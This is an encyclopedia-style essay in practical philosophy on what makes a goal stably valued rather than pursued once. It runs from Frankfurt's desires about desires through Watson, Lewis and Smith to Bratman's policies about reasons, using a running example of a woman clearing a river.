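# What makes a goal stably held rather than pursued once: valuing and reasons in practical philosophy

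## Pursuing an end once and holding it over time

In practical philosophy, the study of action and the reasons for it, valuing is the attitude people have toward things that matter to them beyond a single act, such as a friendship, a craft or a place. A person can act for an end without valuing it, and philosophers disagree about what else valuing requires. The modern debate began in 1971, when Harry Frankfurt published an essay on desires about desires. Later philosophers have proposed that valuing requires policies about reasons, commitments of the will, or lasting patterns of emotion and deliberation. The answer matters to anyone who has to infer another agent's values from their actions and words.

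Suppose Mara spends a morning clearing rubbish from a river. She may have joined the volunteers on a whim, because a friend asked her to, because the council paid her, or because she values the river. A film of her morning would look the same in all four cases, so neither a person nor a computer program could work out her goal from the footage alone.

### Ends, desires and intentions

An end, or goal, is what an agent acts to achieve. If the council pays Mara, her end is the money, and the clean river is a means to it. If she acts on a whim, clearing the rubbish is her end for a few hours, and then she drops it. This is one-off pursuit, in which an agent acts for an end on one occasion and has no lasting attitude to it. The case of the friend is less simple because Mara may well value Jonas. If she does, a lasting attitude explains her morning's work, but it is directed at Jonas rather than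 the river.

Desire is a wider notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, Mara can desire a clean river while she sleeps, or on a Saturday when she wants something else more. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to how good a thing appears, or to what keeps drawing a person's attention.

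An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake, while a merely instrumental desire is for something only as a means. The paid Mara has an instrumental desire to fill her rubbish bags. For the Mara who values the river, filling the bags is itself a way of looking after it, so philosophers call her desire to fill them a realizer desire. Most desires are inactive most of the time. Mara's wish for a clean river may play no part in her thoughts all winter. It is then a standing desire, whereas an occurrent desire is one currently active in the mind. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and treat standing ones as dispositions to produce them.

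An intention adds commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word "intention" and its relatives. On Friday night Mara intends to go to the river the next day. On Saturday she goes with the intention of pleasing Jonas. She also pulls out the bicycle wheel intentionally, rather than dislodging it by slipping. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that even a person's strongest desire can fall short of an intention. Someone who intends to do something tends not to reopen the question and reasons about how to do it, so Mara looks for her gloves and sets an alarm. Yet the intention can be gone by one o'clock, and it is equally consistent with all four stories.

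### Reasons, and treating something as a reason

If asked why she went, Mara might answer that the plastic is choking the fish, that Jonas asked her, or that the council pays sixty pounds. Each answer gives a motivating reason, a consideration in light of which she acted. A justifying reason, which most of the literature calls a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Someone can do the right thing for a motivating reason that does not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax.

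People also act on falsehoods. If the river has held no fish for thirty years, the fish gave Mara no justifying reason to go, although the thought of them motivated her. The fact that she believed there were fish explains why she went. On this usage, which is partly stipulated, her goal and her desire are not motivating reasons, because she does not act in light of either.

Acting on a whim is hard to classify. Elizabeth Anscombe discussed things people do intentionally for no particular reason, and Mara's morning may be one of them. More probably, she thought it looked fun, in which case she had a reason, though a slight one. In a well-known example adapted from Warren Quinn, a person turns on a radio simply because they are disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so. This person seems to act for no reason. The disposition could last a lifetime without changing that, so duration alone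 does not turn an urge into something the person values.

Treating a consideration as a reason means giving it weight in favour of acting when one deliberates. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe deliberation as a person's attempt to weigh, from their own point of view, what speaks for and against the actions open to them. A consideration can have weight and still be outweighed. Suppose Mara's daughter falls ill the following Saturday. Mara counts the river's state in favour of going but stays at home. She has still treated the river's state as a reason, though an observer would see only that she stayed at home.

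Philosophers disagree about what it is to treat a consideration as a reason. It may be to believe that the consideration counts in favour of the act, or it may be closer to perception, in which the consideration merely seems to count in favour of it. Young children and animals are a problem for the more demanding accounts, since they appear to act for reasons while lacking the concepts that such a belief requires.

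### Dispositions

Whether Mara would give the river weight next month depends on her dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody strikes it. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) say that valuing involves dispositions to behave, to feel and to deliberate. In their example, someone who values nature tends to engage with it, support policies that protect it, feel sad when they see it destroyed, and take its interest into account when deciding how to live.

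The four Maras differ in how they would respond to conditions that did not arise that Saturday.

| Why Mara went | What would have kept her at home | In March, a factory fouls the river |
|---|---|---|
| On a whim | Rain, or a walk by another road | She reads the headline and turns the page |
| For Jonas | Jonas cancelling | She wonders whether Jonas has heard |
| For pay | No pay | She asks whether there will be work |
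| She values the river | An emergency, or news that the river was already clean | She is upset, goes to look, and writes to the council |

A longer record of her conduct would help, but it could still mislead, because something outside an agent can hide a disposition or imitate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) has examples of both. A glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, but many philosophers hold that it is still disposed to break and that the packing masks the disposition. Choi and Gundersen reply that the wrapped glass has only a disposition to break when struck without the packing. The same question arises about Mara in a year when she is too exhausted to think about rivers. Exhaustion may be masking her old dispositions, or she may have lost them for now.

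Imitation is the opposite error. In an example by David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it breaks whenever anyone strikes it because a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart. Jonas could play the same role for Mara. If he calls her whenever there is a spill, she may turn up every time for ten years, but she will be responding to his calls.

### Three senses of "stable"

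How strongly a person wants something is separate from how stably she wants it. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, the philosophers Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a woman who wants equally strongly to watch late-night films and to play the guitar. Her desire to watch films would fade if she thought about it and learned more, but her desire to play would not. They call stable desires robust and the others fragile. What she would pay for one thing over the other shows how strong her desires are at one time, while their stability is a fact about her over a stretch of time.

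The word "stable" covers three things, each of which can occur without the other two. An attitude may last from one time to another. It may have its effects in different contexts, including ones where serving the end takes a different form or demands more of the person. It may also survive reflection or temptation.

A man on Mara's street picked up cans along the towpath every Saturday for twenty years without ever endorsing the habit. On Sundays he walked past the same kind of cans in town. When his daughter asked why he bothered, he found he had no answer, and within a month he stopped.

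Young people often hold ideals that affect many parts of their lives but don't last long. Sayre-McCord and Smith imagine a student who comes home from college every couple of months with new ideals. She is a vegetarian and a socialist on one visit, and a libertarian who eats meat a few visits later. Each set of ideals may govern what she eats, how she votes and what she argues about at dinner until she reconsiders it.

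Suppose a man runs a marathon to win a bet. At thirty kilometres he badly wants to stop, but he thinks it over, decides again to finish, and does. He never runs again. He kept his end through both temptation and reflection, but he pursued it only once, and it affected nothing else in his life.

Someone who sincerely committed herself to protecting a river yesterday has held that goal for only a day, yet perhaps nothing will ever change her mind. Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish a desire's actual survival from its counterfactual survival, meaning whether it would persist under experience, new information and reflection, and they rely on the counterfactual kind. Her desire can meet that standard from the first day. But it is hard to tell whether it does, since an enthusiast who moves from fad to fad will also insist that this time she won't change her mind.

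A person can also endorse a goal on reflection and still give in to temptation. Wallace and Kiesewetter illustrate weakness of will with someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to a conference paper. An addict's desire, by contrast, may outlast every argument and resolution against it. A desire can be robust because a person has thought hard and sees many connected reasons for it, or because of a fixation or a childhood trauma. Sayre-McCord and Smith therefore give robustness no normative significance by itself.

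### Judging valuable, wanting strongly, doing often

Valuing is easily confused with three other things, most often with judging something valuable. In Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example, a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without any emotional or motivational investment in them. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) gives a reason why this is not a failing. Valuing takes time and feeling, which people have in limited amounts, but there is in principle no limit to the number of things whose value they can judge. Mara, for example, may think every river in Europe is worth protecting but value only one of them.

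Kubala also argues for the reverse case, in which someone values a thing he believes is worthless. Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless, but he is living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup and gets caught up in it. He studies the German players, suffers when Spain score in the final, and thinks his feelings are entirely appropriate. Asked whether football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. To answer the objection that Rafael values only the buzz of the tournament, Kubala looks at what he does once it is over. If he keeps following matches and caring who wins, he probably values football.

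Sayre-McCord and Smith would disagree, because they define valuing as desiring a thing and believing it good. They argue that a person could not value what she wants while thinking that her desire would not survive rational scrutiny. This argument is weaker in Rafael's case, because he sees no reason to change and does not regard his enthusiasm as a mistake. It shows that valuing is hard to combine with a low opinion of one's own desire, but leaves open whether valuing also requires a high opinion of the object.

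The strength of a desire is also a poor guide to whether a goal is stably held. By noon Mara may want a cold drink far more than a clean river. Burdman (2025) argues that strength has several dimensions, though it is usually measured by which desire a person would act on if she could satisfy only one and all else were equal. A person's readiness to act also varies with mood and sleep, so a tired parent may do less for a child while wanting the child's welfare just as much.

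People can pursue an end often without valuing it for its own sake. A council worker may clear litter from a river fifty Saturdays a year and feel nothing for the river. Kubala also offers a test here: people who value a thing only instrumentally would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get its benefits elsewhere. The council worker would stack shelves instead for the same money. An emigrant who grew up by the river may still care about it, and be upset by news of a spill, without ever clearing litter from it again.

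A person can still value something for its usefulness. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, argues that valuing one thing for the sake of another means adopting certain reasons because one wants the first to contribute to the second. A woman who rents out canoes could value the river this way and give weight to its condition every season until she retires.

### Three questions for any account

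An account of valuing has to explain what valuing involves beyond acting for an end once. It must distinguish Mara's whim from her devotion even if the two mornings are alike, and the difference it identifies should determine in what sense, if any, valuing is stable. It must also specify whether valuing the river means treating its condition as a reason, believing that it is one, or having some attitude that requires neither. Finally, it must explain why people who value a river tend to be moved to turn up, while people who merely judge it valuable often are not.

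The definition that Sayre-McCord and Smith favour accounts well for motivation, because it includes desire. On reasons, they deliberately leave open what believing a thing good amounts to, though they find it plausible that anyone who values a thing is committed to the idea that the desire for it would appropriately survive experience, information and reflection. But the definition does not require the desire to survive in fact. If Mara, on her whim, wanted the river clean and believed a clean river good only until one o'clock, then by this definition she valued it for a morning. Frankfurt came to think that what matters to a person has to last longer than that, and he made duration part of the attitude itself, which he called caring.

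## Desires about desires, and caring: 1971 to 1992

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. A dog can want food and want to stay out of the rain, but Frankfurt thought that only a person can also want to be less greedy. How long a desire lasts played no part in this first theory.

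### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, or that would move them when the time came. A person's will can differ from what they intend, because a stronger desire may override a settled intention.

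Some second-order desires are desires to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew how the craving felt. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he may have no desire to take it, and he may put it out of his own reach before the craving begins. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act. His example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. This man must already want to concentrate, whereas the doctor need not want the drug at all.

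Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton has no preference about which of its desires should prevail, though it may be clever and may deliberate at length about how to get what it wants. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults sometimes act wantonly.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. He never does, and he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to renew it. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it,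 but he also wants it to move him, so Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt offered this as a theory of persons and free will. As a theory of valuing, it would require very little. A second-order volition is only a preference, and Frankfurt allows that someone may form one capriciously, for any reason or none. It can also be brief. Suppose Mara suddenly wishes for a clean river and, on the same whim, wants that wish to get her out of the door instead of her wish to stay in bed. She then has a second-order volition, but it is gone by one o'clock, and she still spent the morning acting on a whim.

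Frankfurt's account also raises a regress. Mara might have a third-order desire about her second-order volition, then a fourth-order desire about that, and Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series. He thought a person could end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. The man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to act on his desire to concentrate can insist that there is no further question about whether he wants to want this. Frankfurt wrote that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

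### Watson's objection and his alternative

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson replied that second-order volitions are themselves desires. If a man wants both to take the drug and to abstain, a desire about those desires adds one more desire to the conflict. Its higher order does not make it more truly his. He may not care whether it prevails, in which case he is a wanton about his second-order desires, and the same can happen at every level above.

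Watson thought the appeal to decisive commitment did not help. If it means only that the person refuses to form desires of a still higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If commitment is something more, the explanation rests on commitment rather than on the orders of desire. People could just as well commit directly to a course of action. Michael Bratman later answered Watson by giving the deciding role to policies about reasons.

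Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order of events wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they prefer, and they may settle on something they had not wanted until then. Once Mara has decided that the river is worth her Saturday, her reasons for going are also reasons to want her desire to go to prevail over her desire to stay in bed, so her second-order volition comes from her judgement about the river.

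His alternative draws on Plato. In the 1975 paper, to value something is to think it good, and thinking it good is itself a source of motivation. Appetites and passions are another source, and they can arise regardless of what the person judges good. Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in what they want, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

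A lasting desire can be alien in the same way, because a person can keep feeling its pull without ever counting it as a reason to act. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but he grants that there is something to be said for sex and that he is giving it up. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Although he has them for years, he never counts them as even a slight reason for acting, so from his own standpoint he loses nothing by abstaining. Similarly, a person raised to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies continuing the marriage.

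Watson describes an agent as having two systems. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with factual beliefs, yield judgements about what to do all things considered. The motivational system consists of whatever moves the agent to act. People act freely to the extent that their values determine what they do. A kleptomaniac does not act freely, because his desire to steal moves him regardless of his judgement.

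This theory directly connects valuing to reasons, since to value something is to count it in favour of acting. Watson is more guarded about motivation. He holds that the two systems must overlap a good deal, and that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that the person did not hold it. But on any given occasion, what moves a person to act can differ from what the person values.

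Watson says little about how long values last. He noticed that a desire can colour a person's judgement, so that someone calls a thing worthwhile only while wanting it. He therefore identifies a person's values with the ends and principles that they would state, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. This rules out opinions that come and go with an appetite, but not the ideals of the student who comes home with new ones every couple of months, because she would defend each set coolly and sincerely. Watson does say that values are "more or less long-term aims", but judging something good does not by itself make the judgement last.

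### Caring and time

In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), Frankfurt argued that caring must last over time, whereas nothing in the nature of wanting requires a desire to endure. A person who cares about something guides themselves by it, which requires some steadiness of conduct. Someone who cared about a thing for only a moment would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse.

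In *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* (2016), B. Scot Rousse explains that this guidance involves being motivated to pursue the good of what one cares about, organising one's activities around it, and being open to hurt when it suffers. People who care about something must also think of themselves as having a future, which is why Frankfurt calls their outlook "inherently prospective". If Mara cares about the river, she will keep Saturdays free for it, and a spill in March will be bad news for her personally. What is good for the river varies from month to month, so caring about it may require her to pull out bicycle wheels in one season and sit through a planning meeting in another. The 1982 idea of caring therefore involves some stability across contexts as well as over time, though it sets no minimum for either.

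Frankfurt returned to caring in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, a pair of lectures given at Stanford in April 2004. He describes a person who idly flicks away a crumb. The person wants to flick it and is content to act on that desire, so their first- and second-order desires don't conflict. But flicking the crumb doesn't matter to them, which Frankfurt distinguishes from its having a very low priority. They wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. Caring about something, by contrast, entails what Frankfurt calls "a commitment to the desire". People who care about something want to go on wanting it, at least until they have reached the goal. They regard neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they are disposed to refresh it if it begins to fade.

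The crumb example shows that a desire and a second-order volition can agree even about the most trivial act. Their agreement holds at one time, whereas caring connects a person's desires at different times, and the 1971 theory lacked this connection. Philip Quinn, reviewing *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt's book of the same year, reports a similar example in which Frankfurt wants an ice cream cone only for the pleasure of eating it, yet it isn't important to him. So wanting a thing for its own sake is not enough for caring either.

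In the lectures, Frankfurt also denies that every desire gives a person a reason. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son, which firing his pistol would satisfy. He has no reason to fire, not even a weak one outweighed by others, because he does not accept the desire as his own. A desire on its own only presents a person with the problem of whether to accept it or shut it out. Its object gains a place among the person's priorities only if the person accepts the desire. Frankfurt treats love as a kind of caring. To love someone is partly to take the fact that an act would serve their good as an especially compelling reason to do it.

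### Whether wanting to go on wanting is enough

Taken literally, the 2004 definition and the 1982 argument can give different answers. Suppose that Mara, elated at the end of her first morning, wants to go on wanting the river clean. By Monday she no longer wants it clean and doesn't mind that she has stopped. On Saturday she wanted her desire to last, but a desire about the future can itself be brief, as hers was. Adding a further desire that this one should last would only raise Watson's question again.

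The disposition to refresh a fading desire is a more useful part of Frankfurt's definition. Mara's desire faded on Sunday and she did nothing about it. Unless something like an illness or a death in the family prevented her, that is good evidence that she was never disposed to keep the desire going and had only a pleasant thought about the future. The wish alone is therefore not enough for caring. Frankfurt claims that caring "integrates the self across time", which requires something that operates at later times, as he had argued in 1982.

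Suppose that in her second winter Mara finds she no longer wants to go to the river, is troubled by this, and puts her name on the rota in the hope that the desire will come back. Frankfurt says a person who cares would do this, but at that point Mara may only want to care. Bennett Helm describes a similar case in *Freedom of the Heart*. Martin, a corporate executive, finds spending time with his wife and two children a chore. He can see intellectually that he is missing something, and he is disturbed to find that he feels no great loss. He resolves to come to care about his family's interests, but he first has to force himself to spend time with them, and his attitudes may or may not follow.

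Helm argues against Frankfurt's earlier analysis, on which people care about something when they wholeheartedly endorse a desire for it, but his counterexamples are also relevant to the later one. Someone can wholeheartedly want to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine, with no conflicting desire, and still not really care about them. Conversely, a father whose child has spurned him may wish he cared less and still care just as much. Helm also describes a 1950s housewife who never considered whether she wanted to run a home but took great pride in running one well.

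The spurned father is the hardest case for the 2004 definition. At least part of him does not want to go on wanting his child's good. If caring were simply wanting to go on wanting, he would care less than the elated Mara did on Saturday, which is absurd. Frankfurt could draw a reply from his insistence that people cannot start or stop loving at will. Quinn also reports that Frankfurt recognised people who love something and do not want to love it, and he describes them as divided within themselves. But if someone can love against their own wishes, the commitment in caring cannot be a second-order desire. It must lie in how the person's will is actually organised, including parts of it that they would change if they could. Helm concludes that caring consists largely in a pattern of emotions.

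Frankfurt's definition of caring also covers cases that are not valuing. The man who ran one marathon to win a bet wanted to go on wanting to finish until he crossed the line. By Frankfurt's standard he cared about finishing, because the clause "at least until the goal has been reached" allows the desire to end there. Rousse borrows a contrast from William Blattner between a scholar who aims to get tenure and one whose identity is that of a teacher. A person can get tenure and leave the goal behind, but being a teacher is never finished and keeps giving the person things to do. Frankfurt's account distinguishes an impulse from a commitment, but it needs a contrast like this one to distinguish a long project from something a person values.

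### Desiring to desire, or believing valuable

Frankfurt and Watson disagree about whether caring or judgement comes first, and Frankfurt argued in the 2004 lectures that caring does. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and that difference must itself be important, since some differences are trivial. So to know whether a thing is important, one must already know which differences are important, and this leads to a regress. Frankfurt thought only facts about what people care about could end it. Like Kubala, he held that people can reasonably take no interest in much that they judge valuable.

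Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston each contributed a paper to the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Smith and Lewis agreed that value has to do with the attitudes people would have under suitable conditions, but Lewis took valuing to be a kind of desire, while Smith took it to be a kind of belief.

In the summary accompanying the 1999 reprint of his paper, Lewis defines values as exactly what people would tend to value under ideal conditions. To use this definition, he had to say what valuing is. It cannot be just desiring, because a thoughtful addict may desire his high without valuing it, and want to be rid of the desire. He does not desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he desires to desire it. Lewis concluded that the addict values what he desires to desire.

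Lewis thought that valuing a thing was not just believing something about it, because then there would be no conceptual reason for valuing to be a favourable attitude. People might hold the belief and be indifferent to the thing, or even against it. In 1988 he also gave a formal argument against the idea that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that they believe it good. A later version of the argument is short enough to give here.

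Let A be the claim that the river is clean and G the claim that a clean river is good. P is Mara's degree of confidence, and V(A) is how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis argued against the idea that V(A) = P(G) whatever she has learned. He assumed that learning A does not change how much she wants A (Invariance). After she learns A, her confidence in G is P(G | A), so the idea and Invariance together imply that P(G | A) = P(G). Now suppose she learns only that at least one of A and G is true. If she had previously given some chance to G, and some chance to A and G both being false, her confidence in G rises, but her confidence in G given A stays the same. The two were equal before and no longer are, although the idea and Invariance together require them to be equal whatever she has learned.

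*Desire Expectation Invariance* reopens the question by dropping Invariance. Versions of the idea that allow only two levels of goodness still fail, but versions that allow many levels and tie rational desire to expected goodness are consistent with decision theory, as long as the content of the claims about value is not fixed. Lewis's result therefore leaves open whether rational desire follows judgements of value in some looser way.

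Lewis's proposal that valuing is desiring to desire makes valuing a favourable attitude, since a desire to desire is itself a desire. It is less clear whether the proposal explains action, because a second-order desire moves a person first to acquire a desire. Frankfurt's doctor desires to desire the drug, so he seeks a craving and locks up the supply, but nobody would say that he values the drug. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake. But a person might want a desire for its own sake and never get it. If Lewis's formula were a complete account of valuing, Martin would already value his family's interests while still finding an evening at home a chore. Watson's question to Frankfurt also applies to Lewis, because someone who desires to desire sobriety may wish to be free of that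 second-order desire.

Smith wanted to keep three claims about moral judgement that appear to conflict. First, people who say that an act is right seem to express a belief, since the sentence can be negated or placed after an "if", like other statements of belief, and people can give reasons for it. Second, the judgement seems to be necessarily connected with motivation. Third, on the view of the mind that Smith took from Hume, motivation requires desire, and no belief about the world guarantees a desire.

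He argued that judgements of desirability are linked to motivation because people judge how desirable their options are in order to act on the result. If someone concluded that an option was desirable and then asked "so what?", no further consideration could move them. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable would not help, because this desire would have to come from a further judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and one could ask "so what?" about that as well.

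Smith accepted that the link can fail, agreeing with Michael Stocker that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can leave people who see all the good to be done with no will to do it. He claimed that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it, which other motives may outweigh, or is irrational. On this account the exhausted Mara, who still thinks she ought to go to the river but feels no motivation to go, fails by a standard of reason. By "irrational" Smith means only that conditions like exhaustion interfere with connections between mental states that would hold in a perfectly rational agent. These conditions also keep people from drawing ordinary inferences.

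This still leaves the question of what the belief is about. In 1989 Smith proposed that an act is right for a person if and only if they would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism: if someone is in pain and a person can do something to relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. His 1992 paper "Valuing: Desiring or Believing?" defended the general view that to value something is to believe it valuable, which he understood as believing that one would desire it if one were fully rational. This helps explain how valuing is connected to motivation. If Mara believes that she would want to go to the river if she were fully rational, but has no desire to go, her desires do not fit her own belief about what they should be. Gaining the desire would make her more coherent.

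In *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997), David Copp disputed both supports of Smith's theory. He denied that what people have reason to do is what they would desire to do if fully rational, and he thought Smith had not shown that a person who judges an act morally required but stays unmoved must be irrational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith argues that his 1994 book gave the wrong account of what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

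One of Smith's own examples from 1989 raises a further difficulty for his view of valuing. Philippa Foot had compared moral people to the citizens of Leningrad, who defended their city through the siege, untroubled that only a contingent love of it united them. Smith replied that justice is different. The citizens could accept that they loved Leningrad because they grew up there, and that people from Berlin would love Berlin. Someone who fights for justice thinks that justice deserves it, and that a person who does not care about it is making a mistake. This seems right about justice, but the citizens surely valued their city, and they did not need to believe that every rational creature would love it. Smith could answer that what a fully rational person would desire depends on their circumstances, including where they grew up, so the belief would be about what is desirable for someone with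 that history. Even that belief is more elaborate than most people have about their home towns, or than Mara needs to have about her river.

The two theories differ on a second-order desire that lasts only a minute. Suppose Mara, listening to a speech, desires for one minute to desire a clean river for its own sake, and then thinks no more about it. On Lewis's account, she valued a clean river for that minute. Nothing in a desire to desire makes it last. In Lewis's theory, any stability comes from what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so a clean river may be a lasting value even though Mara valued it only for a minute.

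On Smith's account, however long the desire lasts, she does not value a clean river unless she believes that it is valuable. Such a belief can be brief, and if she held it for a minute, she valued a clean river for a minute. But the belief is about what she would desire if she were fully rational, and a change of mood does not change that. If she believed it on Saturday and denies it on Monday, and nothing relevant has changed, she was wrong on one of the two days. Smith's theory therefore gives people a reason to be constant but does not guarantee that they will be. Frankfurt's caring must actually last, and it does not require a belief about an ideal self.

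Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that desiring something, valuing it and believing it good differ much. In *desiring valuing and believing good* (2012), he imagines aliens who consistently act, feel and think in ways that favour gold over molybdenum. He thinks we could rightly say that they value gold more, and that they believe it more valuable, while knowing almost nothing about how they work inside. Almost the same pattern of action, feeling and thought makes both statements true, and desiring gold more involves almost the same dispositions. This is plausible when a person's actions, feelings and thoughts all favour the same thing. The addict, Martin and the exhausted Mara are hard to describe because theirs don't, and a theory of valuing has to say which part of the pattern matters most.

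### Watson's retraction

Watson had given up the view that valuing is believing valuable by the time Smith defended it. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson wrote that his earlier paper had conflated valuing with judging good. A person can judge something good and fail to value it, because people are not always motivated by such judgements and do not always identify with them. Smith's theory can accommodate some of these cases because it concerns judgements about what it is desirable for the person to do. On his view, someone who calls the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no wish to read them need not be irrational.

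Watson's examples in the other direction are harder for his 1975 theory to explain. A person may throw themselves into something they do not judge best because it is fun or thrilling and they love doing it. They may think it a pity that it isn't also the best thing to do, and go ahead without compunction. Unlike the unwilling addict, they are not compelled, and they are not confused about what they think. By the 1975 theory their action does not come from their values, yet they stand behind it completely. Kubala's Rafael goes further, following football while thinking it worthless. Watson did not return to Frankfurt's hierarchy, which he still thought inadequate. He accepted that people identify with some of their motives and not with others, but admitted that he had no illuminating account of what this identification is.

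## Policies about what counts as a reason: Bratman from 1987

Michael Bratman published *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* in 1987, the same year Watson admitted that he could not explain what it is to identify with a motive. The book was about intention rather than valuing, but Bratman used its theory to explain both identification and valuing over the next twenty years. He argued that people identify with a desire when they have a policy of treating it as a reason, and that valuing something means wanting it and having such a policy.

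### Intentions, plans and policies

Bratman regards intentions as parts of plans. When Mara plans on Monday to spend Saturday at the river, she treats the question as settled, and her plan rules out anything that would clash with the trip, such as a film with a friend. She can still want to be both at the river and at the cinema, knowing that she can't do both, but she can't sensibly intend both.

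Most plans start out incomplete, and people fill in the details as the time approaches. Meanwhile, they keep to the plan unless they have a special reason to reconsider. According to Elijah Millgram's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman first defended this inertia by arguing that human minds are too limited to rethink everything all the time. An intention is therefore steadier than a passing desire, though good reasons can still overturn it.

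For Bratman, a policy is an intention for a recurring kind of situation. Mara might have a policy of going to the river on the first Saturday of every month. She would then go regularly, but perhaps only because the council pays her each time or because Jonas likes the company.

Bratman therefore turned to policies about deliberation, which he calls self-governing policies. These are general intentions about which considerations to treat as reasons, and with what weight. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, illustrates them with a university department's hiring committee, which might decide in advance to give an applicant's area of research a great deal of weight, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank. These policies determine how the committee will reason about whoever applies, but don't by themselves pick a candidate.

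Mara could likewise have a policy of treating the river's condition as a reason to do whatever would protect it. Her Saturday policy gets her to the river twelve times a year. The policy about reasons also affects how she votes, whether she sits through a planning meeting, and whether she takes a job at the factory upstream. She follows it even on the Saturday she stays at home because her daughter is ill, since she still gives the river some weight but gives her daughter more. Such a policy can therefore stay the same while the conduct it leads to varies widely.

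### From a policy to valuing

Bratman published *Valuing and the Will* in 2000 and developed his account of valuing in essays over the next few years. As Millgram reconstructs it, a person values something when she wants it and has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a justifying consideration when she deliberates. The policy must also meet several other conditions.

The policy has to be effective, meaning that Mara deliberates as she does because of it. A New Year's resolution to put the river first would not be enough if her decisions went on as before. She must also be satisfied with the policy. Bratman adapts this term from Frankfurt and uses it to mean that she has no other self-governing policy that conflicts with this one. She would not meet this condition if she also had a policy of letting nothing count against her career. A passing wish to be rid of the river policy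 would not matter, because it might be only a whim.

She also cannot hold the policy only for what she gains by holding it, such as money from the council for adopting it. Bratman adds that the policy must support its own influence on her and must work in the way its content suggests. Millgram gives the example of a writer whose rule is never to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the literature and reorganised his files. This rule fails the last condition because its real function is to put off writing.

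Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, summarizes what Bratman thinks it takes to endorse a desire. The person has formed a policy of treating the desire as giving her a reason, has no conflicting policy about which desires to treat this way, and either treats it this way or is prepared to. Shemmer points out that she need not believe the desire really gives her a reason. Bratman differs here from Smith, and from Watson in his 1975 paper, who both make valuing a matter of what a person believes or judges. Since the last condition requires only that she be prepared to treat the desire as a reason, the emigrant who grew up by the river can value it even if she never again has a decision to make about it.

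The definition handles several cases that caused trouble for Frankfurt and Lewis. Frankfurt's doctor wants to feel the craving for a drug, but he has no policy of counting the craving in favour of taking it. The man who ran one marathon to win a bet had a plan for a single race, and he needed no general policy about what to count as a reason. Mara, in the case of the whim, has no policy either. If she announced at noon that she would always give the river weight in her decisions, and by Monday the thought no longer affected her at all, she probably never formed a policy, since forming one involves becoming disposed to keep to it. But a woman who sincerely adopted such a policy yesterday already values the river.

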